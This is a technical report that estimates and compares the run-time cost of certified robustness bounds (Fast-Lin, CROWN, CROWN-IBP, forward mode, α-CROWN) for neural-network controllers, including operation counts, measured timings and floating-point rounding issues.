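A smaller area for each neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound on the output. Lyu, Guo and colleagues found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that the area rule usually beat a fixed slope of 0 on an ordinary MNIST classifier, but did much worse on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with interval bounds. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, interval bounds proved the right answer for 29.9 per cent of images. With the area rule, CROWN-IBP, a version of CROWN that needs less computation, proved it for only 14.3 per cent, and a second such version proved it for none. With a slope of 0, both reached about 30 per cent.

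The cause is at the left end of the graph, where a lower line with slope 1 falls to $l$, while the interval method's lower bound stays at 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. With a slope of 0, the lines are at least as close to the graph as the interval box, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the final bounds are then never looser than interval bounds. The gain on the interval-trained network was still tiny, because most of its neurons were inactive, and linear and interval bounds treat inactive neurons identically. But in an ordinarily trained network, they found more than 95 per cent of the neurons unstable. If controllers behave like these classifiers, linear bounds are worth the extra computation mainly for policies trained without interval bounds in their loss.

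Linear bounds also loosen with depth. Weng and colleagues measured the largest pixel error that Fast-Lin could certify on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, and compared it with the smallest error an attack needed to change the network's answer. The true tolerance lies between the two. The attack's error was about 4 times the certified one with one hidden layer, 7 times with two, and 16 times with three. On two small networks with 20 neurons per layer, the true tolerance, computed with an exact solver, was 2.5 and 3 times the certified value.

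### Counting the matrix products

In a backward pass, each neuron of layer $k$ has its own row of $A$. Multiplying that row by $W^{(k-1)}$, then $W^{(k-2)}$ and so on down to $W^{(1)}$ takes as many multiply-adds as a forward pass through the same layers. Bounding layer $k$ therefore costs $n_k$ partial forward passes:

$$C = \sum_{k=2}^{m} n_k \left( n_0 n_1 + n_1 n_2 + \dots + n_{k-2} n_{k-1} \right).$$

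If every layer has $n$ neurons, including the input and output, the term for layer $k$ is $n \cdot (k-1)n^2$. The terms sum to $\tfrac12 m(m-1)n^3$, or $O(m^2 n^3)$, while a forward pass takes $m n^2$. The ratio is $\tfrac12 (m-1) n$, half the number of hidden neurons. Lyu and colleagues give the same quadratic growth with the number of layers for CROWN.

For the example network, the formula gives three products:

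- The 64 neurons of the second hidden layer need 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 multiply-adds to reach the input.
- The 11 outputs need 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 to get past the second hidden layer.
- They need another 11 × 64 × 10 = 7,040 to reach the input.

The total is 93,056 multiplications, or 17 times as many as a forward pass. Scaling by the slopes, adding up the constants and applying the dual norm take up to about 19,000 more, which would raise the ratio to about 21. The counts below leave these out. If the controller also needs the ordinary Q-values, computing them adds 1 to the ratio.

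CROWN uses separate matrices for lower and upper bounds, which doubles the first of these products. If the controller needs only lower bounds on the Q-values, CROWN therefore takes 134,016 multiply-adds, 25 times as many as a forward pass.

### Where the general formula misleads

Half the number of hidden neurons would be 64 for the example network, nearly four times the actual ratio. The general formula assumes that every layer is equally wide, but this controller has only 10 inputs and 11 outputs. With $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, the exact count is

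$$C = (m-2)\left[\tfrac12 (m-3)\, n^3 + (n_0 + n_m)\, n^2\right] + n_0 n_m n,$$

and a forward pass takes $(m-2)n^2 + (n_0 + n_m)n$. For wide layers, the ratio approaches

$$n_0 + n_m + \tfrac12 (m-3)\, n.$$

A network with two hidden layers has $m = 3$, so the last term vanishes and the ratio cannot exceed 10 + 11 = 21 at any layer width. Bounds on the second hidden layer's neurons can be written in terms of the 10 inputs with one matrix product, and only the bounds on the 11 outputs have to pass through the large matrix between the hidden layers. The cubic term first appears with a third hidden layer, because the bounds on all of its neurons must pass through that matrix. The table gives Fast-Lin's counts for controllers with 10 inputs and 11 outputs.

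| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Forward pass | Linear bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 5,440 | 93,056 | 17 |
| 2 | 128 | 19,072 | 358,144 | 19 |
| 2 | 256 | 70,912 | 1,404,416 | 20 |
| 3 | 64 | 9,536 | 441,216 | 46 |
| 3 | 128 | 35,456 | 2,799,360 | 79 |
| 3 | 256 | 136,448 | 19,557,888 | 143 |
| 4 | 64 | 13,632 | 1,051,520 | 77 |
| 4 | 128 | 51,840 | 7,337,728 | 142 |
| 4 | 256 | 201,984 | 54,488,576 | 270 |
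| 8 | 64 | 30,016 | 6,114,176 | 204 |
| 8 | 128 | 117,376 | 46,462,720 | 396 |
| 8 | 256 | 464,128 | 361,983,488 | 780 |

The choice between width and depth therefore matters much more for the bounds than for the forward pass. A network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons needs half as many multiply-adds for a forward pass as one with two layers of 256, but twice as many for the bounds. An engineer who plans to compute linear bounds at run time has a reason to prefer the wider, shallower network if it controls the system equally well.

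Inputs that are known exactly reduce the count further. If only the other agent's two position coordinates are uncertain, as in Everett and colleagues' task, the remaining eight inputs are constants for the current step, and the computer can add their contribution to the first layer's bias. With $n_0 = 2$, computing the bounds takes 54,656 multiply-adds, 10 times as many as a forward pass.

Skipping backward passes for stable neurons also reduces computation. Luna, the C++ program of LeCates and Wu, computes interval bounds first, then runs backward passes only for the neurons that are unstable under those bounds. Tighter limits on a stable neuron's input would not improve the result, since its ReLU is already linear. If half of the example network's second hidden layer were stable, this would remove 20,480 multiply-adds, minus the operations needed to compute the intervals. But the number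 of stable neurons changes from one observation to the next, so a controller with a fixed deadline still has to allow time for the full number of multiply-adds.

### Does the run time grow linearly?

For each layer, Fast-Lin needs as many forward passes as the layer has neurons, so its run time does not grow linearly with the size of the network. Weng and colleagues write that the computation for each layer is similar to that of the matrix products in forward propagation. This is accurate if the forward pass is on a batch of $n$ inputs, which also multiplies one $n \times n$ matrix by another.

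Their own timings show faster growth. In 2018 they ran Fast-Lin on one thread of an Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 processor at 2.0 GHz. For each image, they searched for the largest certifiable error, computing the bounds up to 15 times. The table lists their times for box-shaped perturbation sets and the number of multiply-adds that the formula gives for computing the bounds once. The first two networks classify MNIST digits and have 784 inputs, while the others classify CIFAR-10 photographs and have 3,072.

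| Hidden layers × neurons | Hidden neurons | Multiply-adds per round | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.8 billion | 1.12 s |
| 3 × 1,024 | 3,072 | 2.7 billion | 2.25 s |
| 6 × 1,024 | 6,144 | 27 billion | 10.6 s |
| 4 × 2,048 | 8,192 | 64 billion | 26.2 s |
| 5 × 2,048 | 10,240 | 103 billion | 37.0 s |

From the first row to the last, the number of hidden neurons grows 5-fold and the number of weights about 12-fold, but the time grows 33-fold, which is faster than linear growth in either. The multiply-adds grow about 125-fold, so the formula overstates the increase across the whole range, probably because processors handle large matrix products more efficiently than small ones. The formula fits the three CIFAR-10 networks well. The smallest needs 26 per cent of the largest one's multiply-adds and took 29 per cent of its time. These comparisons are approximate because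 the number of search steps may differ between networks.

A controller has a fixed perturbation set and needs only one round of bounds per step, so its run time would be a fraction of those in the table, though the growth rate with network size is the same.

### Interval bounds for the hidden layers

In a deep network, most of the computation goes into bounding the many neurons in the hidden layers. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for certified training, computes the hidden layers' bounds with intervals and runs a single backward pass from the outputs. For the example network, the intervals take 9,472 multiply-adds and the backward pass takes 52,096. The total of 61,568 is 11 times as many as a forward pass takes.

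The ratio now has an upper limit that does not depend on the network's width or depth. Computing the intervals takes two passes through the hidden layers, and the backward pass takes one for each output, so bounding 11 Q-values takes less computation than 13 forward passes. A controller with a single output would need about three.

Interval bounds overestimate the range of each hidden neuron, so some stable neurons appear unstable, and the lines around the truly unstable ones lie further apart. This matters little in a network with two hidden layers, where only the second layer's ranges can get worse. In a deep network, the interval errors accumulate and may remove most of the benefit of the backward pass.

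The saving can also disappear when few inputs are uncertain. With two uncertain inputs, the linear bounds for the example network's second hidden layer take 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 multiply-adds in their main product. The layer's interval bounds take the same number, so there is little reason to accept the looser lines.

### Forward mode

Back-substitution needs a new backward pass from every layer. Forward mode avoids this by storing, for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input, and updating both in one pass through the network. Xu and colleagues include both modes in auto_LiRPA. Lyu and colleagues developed a similar forward method called linear bound propagation (LBP), a term this report uses more broadly.

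The update resembles interval arithmetic, with a list of $n_0$ coefficients in place of each number. To form the new lower function, each positive weight multiplies the previous neuron's lower function, and each negative weight multiplies its upper function. The centre and radius form works here too, so each layer after the first takes two matrix products of size $n_k \times n_{k-1} \times n_0$. The bounds therefore take less than $2n_0$ times the computation of a forward pass, and this computation grows linearly with the number of layers.

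Forward mode needs slightly more multiply-adds than Fast-Lin for the example network (96,000), but fewer in larger networks. With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, it takes as much computation as 20 forward passes, compared with 143 for Fast-Lin. Forward mode also suits controllers whose states have few uncertain entries. With two uncertain inputs, the example network needs 19,200 multiply-adds for the coefficients and 9,600 for the constant terms, which are no longer negligible. The total is equivalent to about 5 forward passes.

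| Method | Example network: multiply-adds | Ratio | Three hidden layers of 256: multiply-adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 10,880 | 2 | 272,896 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | 61,568 | 11 | 1,737,216 | 13 |
| Fast-Lin | 93,056 | 17 | 19,557,888 | 143 |
| Forward mode | 96,000 | 18 | 2,677,760 | 20 |
| CROWN | 134,016 | 25 | 37,645,824 | 276 |

Forward mode loses some of the dependence that back-substitution preserves. Suppose an unstable neuron affects an output through two later neurons, once positively and once negatively. Back-substitution adds the two effects into one coefficient before selecting a line, so they can cancel. Forward mode has already fixed a line on each path, and the gaps between the lines add up.

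Lyu and colleagues prove how the methods rank in tightness when all of them use a lower slope of 0. CROWN is at least as tight as a hybrid that uses forward mode for the hidden layers and a backward pass for the outputs. The hybrid is at least as tight as forward mode or CROWN-IBP, and both are at least as tight as intervals. Neither forward mode nor CROWN-IBP is always tighter than the other. In 2021, the average time per image on an ordinary MNIST classifier and an NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X GPU was 6 milliseconds for intervals, 11 for CROWN-IBP, 27 for forward mode, 32 for the hybrid and 250 for CROWN.

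### Partial back-substitution

Relaxed-CROWN, as Lyu and colleagues call it, is a method between the two modes. It goes back a limited number of layers and then substitutes linear functions that it has already stored. Going back one layer gives forward mode, and going all the way back gives CROWN. With a limit of $v$ layers, each hidden layer needs at most $v - 1$ of the large $n \times n \times n$ products, so for a fixed $v$ the run time grows with $m$ instead of $m^2$.

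In a network with eight hidden layers, bounding the hidden layers with Fast-Lin's parallel lines takes 21 large matrix products under full back-substitution. Limiting back-substitution to three layers reduces this to 11, but loosens the bounds because effects that cancel only over a longer stretch of the network no longer do so. A controller with two hidden layers needs none of these large products, so it gains little from the limit.

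### Image inputs and convolutions

A controller that takes camera images loses the advantages of a small input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so forward mode could require the computation of up to about 6,000 forward passes in a fully connected network. In back-substitution, the product that reaches the input becomes one of the largest.

Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This keeps the forward pass short even though the layers have many neurons. A layer with 32 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 32,768 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has about 1.07 billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes in single precision. With convolutions, many of these entries are zero, but each step backwards spreads a neuron's coefficients over a larger patch of the image, so the memory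 saving shrinks with depth.

Lyu and colleagues ran into this limit with CROWN, which used more than 12 gigabytes of memory for one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. For a larger network, it took about half an hour per image on an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v4 processor. Newer software and hardware are much faster. In 2026, LeCates and Wu's program took 13.3 seconds per case on an NVIDIA A100 GPU for CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. That time includes 20 rounds of adjusting the slopes, each repeating the whole CROWN calculation, so a single round would take much less.

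CROWN-IBP avoids the large matrices because its only backward pass uses coefficient matrices with one row per output. For 11 actions and a layer of 32,768 neurons, it stores about 360,000 coefficients instead of a billion. This makes it more practical for a controller that takes camera images as input, as long as the interval bounds on the hidden layers are tight enough for the final bounds to be useful.

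## Measured overhead, from operation counts to milliseconds

Everett and colleagues timed two controllers on the same processor, with and without Fast-Lin bounds. Their results show how much a small network's measured run time can differ from an estimate based on its operation count.

### How CARRL chooses an action

CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) is an addition to an ordinary deep Q-network, which learns from exact observations. In operation, the observation may be wrong, so CARRL takes the action whose Q-value has the highest Fast-Lin lower bound. If the stated errors are all zero, the bounds equal the Q-values and CARRL acts exactly like the ordinary network.

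A controller that knew the exact minimum of each action's Q-value over the perturbation set would never pick an action whose Q-value could fall to a level that another action's Q-value stays above throughout the set. CARRL is certain to pick the same action as this controller when no neuron is unstable, which the computer can check at each step.

Everett and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts a penalty for the width of each action's range, so the controller prefers actions that depend little on the uncertain inputs. This variant also needs upper bounds, but with Fast-Lin they add little computation. The method also works for policy networks that score a fixed list of actions without estimating Q-values, since the bounds apply to any network output.

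### Robustness in two simulated tasks

In cartpole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. With exact observations, the ordinary controller scored 200. An attacker who could shift each of the four measurements by up to 0.075 reduced its score to 105. CARRL, with an assumed error of 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack.

The collision-avoidance vehicle earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. Collisions under attack became rarer as the assumed error in the other agent's position grew. The average reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2.0, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

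Loose bounds explain part of this excessive caution. In one example with a large perturbation set, dense sampling found no Q-value below 0.3 for one action, but the certified bound was 0.16. Cautious actions also took the vehicle into situations that were rare in training, where the network's Q-values were less reliable. Still, in both examples that the paper plots, the certified bounds were higher, and so less pessimistic, than the Q-values from a common shortcut that treats the other agent as a larger object covering all its possible positions.

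### Timings on a desktop processor

The 2020 timings come from one Intel i7-6700K, a desktop processor released in 2015. The software computed the bounds for all actions in parallel.

| | Cartpole | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers × neurons | 2 × 4 | 2 × 64 |
| Actions | 2 | 11 |
| Forward pass alone | 0.24 ± 0.03 ms | 0.30 ± 0.04 ms |
| With bounds | 0.68 ± 0.06 ms | 1.85 ± 1.62 ms |
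| Overhead ratio, measured | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Overhead ratio, from multiply-adds | 3.2 | about 17 |

A forward pass through the cartpole network takes 16 + 16 + 8 = 40 multiply-adds, and Fast-Lin's matrix products take 128, a ratio of 3.2. Including the first layer's product with the observation raises the ratio to 3.6. The paper does not give the number of inputs for collision avoidance, so the ratio of 17 assumes the 10 inputs of the running example. It would be 14 with 6 inputs and 20 with 15. The timed calculation may also include an ordinary forward pass, which would add 1 to each operation ratio.

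The cartpole ratios nearly agree, but the measured ratio for collision avoidance is about a third of the one from the operation count.

### Fixed software costs

The collision-avoidance network needs 136 times as many multiply-adds as the cartpole network, but its forward pass took only 25 per cent longer. Even at one billion multiply-adds per second, a low rate for this processor, its 5,440 multiply-adds would take about 5 microseconds, less than 2 per cent of the measured 0.30 ms. At the same rate, the 93,056 multiply-adds for the bounds would take about 5 per cent of the measured 1.85 ms. The paper does not break the times down, but most of the remainder was probably fixed time spent on tasks such as interpreting the program and starting each library routine.

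In a very small network, the measured ratio therefore depends mainly on how many routines each calculation calls. As the network grows, arithmetic takes more of the time and the measured ratio approaches the operation-count ratio. To estimate how quickly this could happen, suppose that the collision-avoidance timings consist entirely of fixed overhead and that additional arithmetic runs at 10 billion multiply-adds per second.

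| Hidden layers × neurons | Operation ratio | Time for a forward pass | Time with bounds | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 64 | 17 | 0.30 ms | 1.86 ms | 6 |
| 2 × 256 | 20 | 0.31 ms | 1.99 ms | 6 |
| 3 × 256 | 143 | 0.31 ms | 3.8 ms | 12 |
| 4 × 256 | 270 | 0.32 ms | 7.3 ms | 23 |
| 8 × 256 | 780 | 0.35 ms | 38 ms | 110 |

These estimates ignore the extra routine calls for deeper networks. They show that a measured ratio of 6 is a poor guide to the ratio for a larger controller. Everett and colleagues suggest that CARRL could run in real time on higher-dimensional tasks, partly because they treat Fast-Lin's run time as growing linearly with network size. For networks with three or more hidden layers, the operation count grows much faster than linearly.

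The fixed overhead of starting each routine can also make the measured slowdown larger than the ratio of operation counts. Interval bounds take twice the multiply-adds of a forward pass, but each layer needs extra routines to convert between centres and radii. In a network with a few dozen neurons, software that starts each of these routines separately could take more than twice as long as a forward pass.

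### The large spread in the second timing

The collision-avoidance time with bounds averages 1.85 ms, with a spread of 1.62 ms. If the spread is a standard deviation, the times cannot follow a bell curve, because about one in eight would be negative. Most runs were probably faster than the mean, while a few took much longer. For example, if 99 runs in 100 took 1.7 ms and one took 18 ms, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the published figures.

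The paper does not explain the slow runs. Fast-Lin's matrix products have the same size for every observation, so the arithmetic is an unlikely cause. More likely causes are set-up work, which is often done the first time a routine is called, coordination of parallel threads, and other programs running on the same computer. An engineer can remove this kind of delay with careful software, but cannot remove the arithmetic. For a controller with a deadline, the slowest run matters more than the mean, but the paper does not report the slowest time.

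### Pong and the exact alternative

The Pong controller reads four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. Its network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The attacker moves the ball down by at most $\epsilon$ pixels. To reverse this, CARRL makes $\epsilon + 1$ versions of the observation, one for each whole-pixel upward shift of the ball from 0 to $\epsilon$. The network evaluates all the versions in parallel, and the controller takes the action whose lowest Q-value across them is highest.

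The controller evaluates eight images to cover the strongest attack tested, a shift of seven pixels. The operation ratio is therefore 8, regardless of network size. The time ratio may be much lower, since a processor can load the weights once and use them for all eight images. The paper gives no timing for Pong, and finding and moving the ball in the full-size frames takes additional time. The average score over 50 games per setting was highest when the assumed shift roughly matched the attacker's.

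This method works because a single whole number describes the error. If the ball could also move sideways by up to seven pixels, there would be 64 versions. If each of the four frames could have its own vertical shift, there would be 8⁴ = 4,096. With that many versions, bounds on a continuous perturbation set would be more attractive, even though they are looser.

### Luna and the cost of starting a program

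More recent timings mostly come from verification tools, which engineers use before deployment. In 2026, LeCates and Wu compared Luna, their C++ program, with the Python library auto_LiRPA. Both ran 20 rounds of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that repeatedly adjusts the slopes. The table gives the average time per case for four sets of networks, three of them from control applications.

| Networks | Parameters | Uncertain inputs | 40 CPU cores: Luna / auto_LiRPA | NVIDIA A100 GPU: Luna / auto_LiRPA |
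|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 1.23 / 6.77 s | 3.79 / 13.08 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 1.41 / 6.19 s | 3.94 / 13.06 s |
| Approximated controllers (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 2.96 / 6.59 s | 4.95 / 11.92 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 18.63 / 45.03 s | 14.45 / 21.22 s |

These times, which look far too long for a control loop, include starting the program and reading the network from a file. A controller would do both only once, when it is switched on. On two trivial networks, where the analysis itself took almost no time, Luna still needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8.

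Subtracting Luna's start-up time from the ACAS Xu figure leaves about 0.9 seconds. Luna adjusts the slopes separately for lower and upper bounds, so those 0.9 seconds cover roughly 40 rounds, at about 20 ms each. This estimate is rough, because Luna's total time on one set of language classifiers averaged 0.47 seconds, less than the start-up time measured separately.

Fixed costs seem to dominate here as well. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, so a forward pass takes 13,000 multiply-adds. One round of CROWN for both lower and upper bounds takes at most about 2.8 million multiply-adds, or 0.3 ms at 10 billion per second. Adjusting the slopes multiplies this by a small factor, so most of the 20 ms is still unexplained.

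LeCates and Wu show that run time depends on the choice of software. On the ACAS Xu networks, Luna computed nearly the same bounds as auto_LiRPA four times as fast on the CPU, mostly because it started faster. LeCates and Wu do not time a forward pass, so their measurements give no overhead ratio.

### The same bounds in different programs

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison that depends less on start-up time. Their compiler, Neuton, turns a short description of how to bound one neuron into code that handles whole layers at once. They tested it on 32 image classifiers.

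For DeepPoly, Neuton's code was on average 13.3 times as fast as ERAN and 7.5 times as fast as IVAN, two libraries with hand-written code. Compared with auto_LiRPA, it was 0.73 times as fast for DeepPoly and 3.0 times as fast for interval bounds. Switching off two of Neuton's optimisations (a storage format that skips empty blocks of coefficients, and rules that merge common sequences of operations) made the code about 30 times slower on average over eight bounding methods. Switching off the storage format alone slowed interval bounds 49-fold.

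Differences this large exceed the 17-fold gap in operation count between linear bounds and a forward pass in the example network. A poor implementation of interval bounds could therefore take longer than a good implementation of Fast-Lin. The storage format would help less in a controller with two fully connected hidden layers, whose coefficient matrices are small and have few empty blocks.

Most of these tests processed images in batches of 10 or 100, while a controller receives one observation per step. Dividing the time for a batch of 100 by 100 gives the average time per image on a busy server. A controller would usually wait longer than that for its bounds, because a single observation leaves much of a GPU idle. ERAN analyses one input at a time, so part of its disadvantage comes from batching and would disappear in a controller.

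### GPUs

Luna does not always run faster on a GPU. It was slower on the A100 machine than on the CPU cores in six of the eleven sets of networks, including all three of the smaller sets in the table. On a set of mostly small test networks, its average time rose from 0.51 to 2.67 seconds. Most of the increase probably comes from setting up the GPU, which a running controller would not repeat. But each operation the processor sends to the GPU also adds a delay, and a small network requires too little arithmetic for the GPU to make up for it.

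Results in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also suggest fixed overhead. The paper compares ways of enclosing all future states of a system, using JAX, a Python library that runs numerical code on GPUs. The interval-based program immrax was only slightly faster than the paper's own method, although its sets were much looser. In up to 95 per cent of cases, immrax's intervals grew until the numbers overflowed and the enclosed volume became infinite. There is less reason to accept such loose intervals if they save so little time on a GPU.

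Newer controllers can also have slow forward passes. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network that imitates an optimisation-based controller for a chemical reactor. Over 16,000 evaluations, one state at a time, the network took 0.59 ms on average and the original controller took 20.73 ms. The network's time is almost twice that of the 2020 collision-avoidance network. These timings exclude any run-time bound calculation.

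The 2020 CARRL timings are the only direct comparison in this report between a controller's forward pass and the same controller with bounds. The report has no ratio measured on current hardware.

### Embedded processors and FPGAs

Many robots run their controllers on small embedded processors. Some use FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. This report does not establish measured overhead ratios for these devices either, but operation counts give a first estimate. The table assumes compiled code with negligible fixed overhead on a processor that completes 100 million multiply-adds per second. Both networks have 10 inputs and 11 outputs.

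| Calculation | Two hidden layers of 64 | Three hidden layers of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 0.05 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Interval bounds | 0.11 ms | 2.7 ms |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.6 ms | 17 ms |
| Forward mode | 1.0 ms | 27 ms |
| Fast-Lin | 0.9 ms | 196 ms |

On this estimate, a slow processor with efficient code would finish Fast-Lin for the smaller network in half the time that Everett and colleagues measured on a desktop computer. But the overhead ratio would be 17 instead of 6, because removing fixed delays shortens the forward pass by a larger factor than it shortens the bound calculation. A low ratio can therefore reflect an inefficient forward pass, and a ratio is hard to interpret without the times used to calculate it.

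Memory is another limit. With 256 neurons per layer, one matrix of coefficients between two hidden layers needs 262 kilobytes in single precision, which is more than some microcontrollers have. Such devices do not have enough memory for large image networks. On the largest network in their tests, Singh and colleagues measured peak memory use of 21.3 gigabytes for DeepPoly with Neuton and 24.0 gigabytes with auto_LiRPA.

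### Rounding in the bound calculation

The formulas for certified bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. Adding from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

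Rounding can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true minimum, making it invalid. The usual remedy is to round every lower value down and every upper value up. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other leading verifiers, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

Safe rounding adds a modest amount of arithmetic to interval bounds. In the centre and radius form, the computer multiplies $W$ by the centres twice, rounding down once and up once, and multiplies $|W|$ by the radii once, rounding up. These three matrix products per layer, compared with two for ordinary interval bounds, total 16,320 multiply-adds for the example network and raise the overhead ratio from 2 to 3. Linear bounds need safe rounding for every coefficient in the backward pass, which would at least double the main products in a straightforward implementation. The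 actual slowdown could be larger, because standard matrix libraries round to the nearest number and do not offer the other modes. This section does not establish a measured run time for safe rounding in a controller.

### Bounds on the network that actually runs

Bounds computed with safe rounding are guaranteed to contain the network's exact mathematical output, but the deployed program computes a rounded version that may fall outside them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval bounds with safe rounding contain the deployed output if they are computed with the same precision and order of additions as the deployed program. If that order is unknown or varies from run to run, the bounds can miss it.

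To test existing verifiers, they built hidden backdoors into versions of a digit classifier by adding a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The sum is 0 or 1 depending on the precision or the order of addition, and one of these values switches on a part of the network that changes the predicted class. In one version, accuracy was 98.11 per cent in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. In another, accuracy on the same GPU and software library was 0.11 per cent for one image at a time and 98.11 per cent for batches of ten, because the batch size affected the order of addition.

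All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks, including DeepPoly and several based on CROWN, missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by order. They all caught the easiest of those three, whose bad output lies within ordinary interval bounds.

An attacker designed these networks to magnify a rounding error. In an ordinary controller, rounding changes the outputs very little, and a standard bound covers it. In single precision, the rounding error in a sum of $n$ products, added in any order, is at most about $n \times 6 \times 10^{-8}$ times the sum of their absolute values. For 64 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 0.00004. Widening each neuron's interval by such a margin, with a similar allowance for rounding in the bounds themselves, would cover every order of addition. This takes about one more matrix product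 per layer, or almost no extra computation if the engineer stores the row sums of $|W|$ in advance and accepts a slightly larger margin. On a backdoored network, the same formula gives a margin wide enough to include the bad output, so the check would correctly fail.

Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, and they suspect that finding the exact range over all orders of addition is NP-hard. A safety margin avoids the need to find that range, but it still depends on the lowest precision the hardware uses and on the library computing each sum in the ordinary way. Some fast convolution methods change more than the order of addition and would need a different margin.

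How much rounding matters also depends on how the bounds are used. CARRL never uses the ordinary output, so only rounding in the bound calculation can affect its guarantee. A warning system lets the ordinary forward pass choose the action, so its bounds have to cover the output the computer actually calculates.

Interval bounds also assume that an activation function never falls when its input rises, and rounding can break this assumption for functions other than ReLU. ReLU keeps the property because a computer calculates $\max(0, z)$ without rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, loses it in single precision. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, so applying SoftSign to the ends of that interval would put the lower bound above the upper one.

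Another option is to verify the controller's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11 per cent of the programs and incorrect ones for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

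On a small embedded controller that runs compiled code in a single thread, the precision and the order of addition are fixed, so an engineer can make the bound calculation follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and has a known maximum rounding error. It is common on FPGAs and microcontrollers, so bounds that hold for the deployed network may be easiest to obtain on the devices with the least computing power.

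## Tighter bounds and what the extra time buys

Fast-Lin encloses each unstable neuron between two lines chosen by a formula, and it computes the bounds once. If time remains in the control step, the computer can tighten the bounds by adjusting the lines, solving linear programs or splitting the problem into cases. These methods take far longer than Fast-Lin. In the one control task where Everett and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with linear programs, the tighter bounds rarely changed the action.

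### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

CROWN chooses the lower line for each neuron separately, based on the area it leaves. α-CROWN instead searches for the slopes of these lines that give the best bound on the output. In the procedure Le and colleagues describe, the computer starts with interval bounds for every layer and an initial set of slopes. In each round, it computes the linear bounds, calculates how the output bound would change with each slope, and moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that improves it. It then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

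A network with one input shows what this can achieve. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 3, and let

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \tfrac12 \max(0, x + 1) + \tfrac12.$$

This equals $|x|/2$, so its true minimum is 0. The second neuron is never negative, so only the first needs to be relaxed. Replacing it with its lower line $\alpha x$ gives $f(x) \ge (\alpha - \tfrac12)x$. CROWN's area rule sets $\alpha = 1$, which gives a certified minimum of −0.5. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.75, Fast-Lin's slope, raises the certified minimum to −0.25, and lowering it to 0.5 gives the true minimum of 0. Below 0.5, the bound loosens again.

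The weights stay fixed, so finding which way to adjust the slopes takes about one extra matrix product for each one in the bound calculation. Each step therefore takes about twice as long as CROWN. For the example network, a step takes about 268,000 multiply-adds, as many as 49 forward passes. Twenty steps take as much arithmetic as roughly 1,000 forward passes.

In 2026, Le and colleagues timed both methods on an NVIDIA RTX 4080 SUPER GPU, using a network with 143,400 parameters that reconstructs images from radio signals. DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query and α-CROWN about 0.11. The times are close because α-CROWN stopped as soon as its bound met the required threshold, which happened in the first round in every successful case. Both methods certified the same 211 of 700 cases, so tuning the slopes certified no additional ones. The 1.41 seconds that LeCates and Wu's program took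 for 20 rounds on the ACAS Xu networks, including start-up, is a better guide to the full run time.

### Linear programs

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. To bound a Q-value, the program uses the network's inputs and the values of its neurons as variables. The weights link these variables by equations, and each unstable neuron with input $z$ and output $h$ has three constraints:

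$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

The linear program's constraints confine each neuron to a triangle around its graph. Fast-Lin and CROWN replace the two lower sides of this triangle with a single line. Everett and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as a greedy solution of the linear program. For the function $|x|/2$, the linear program finds the exact minimum of 0, as α-CROWN did. With the best possible slopes, α-CROWN always gives the same bound as the linear program if both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons.

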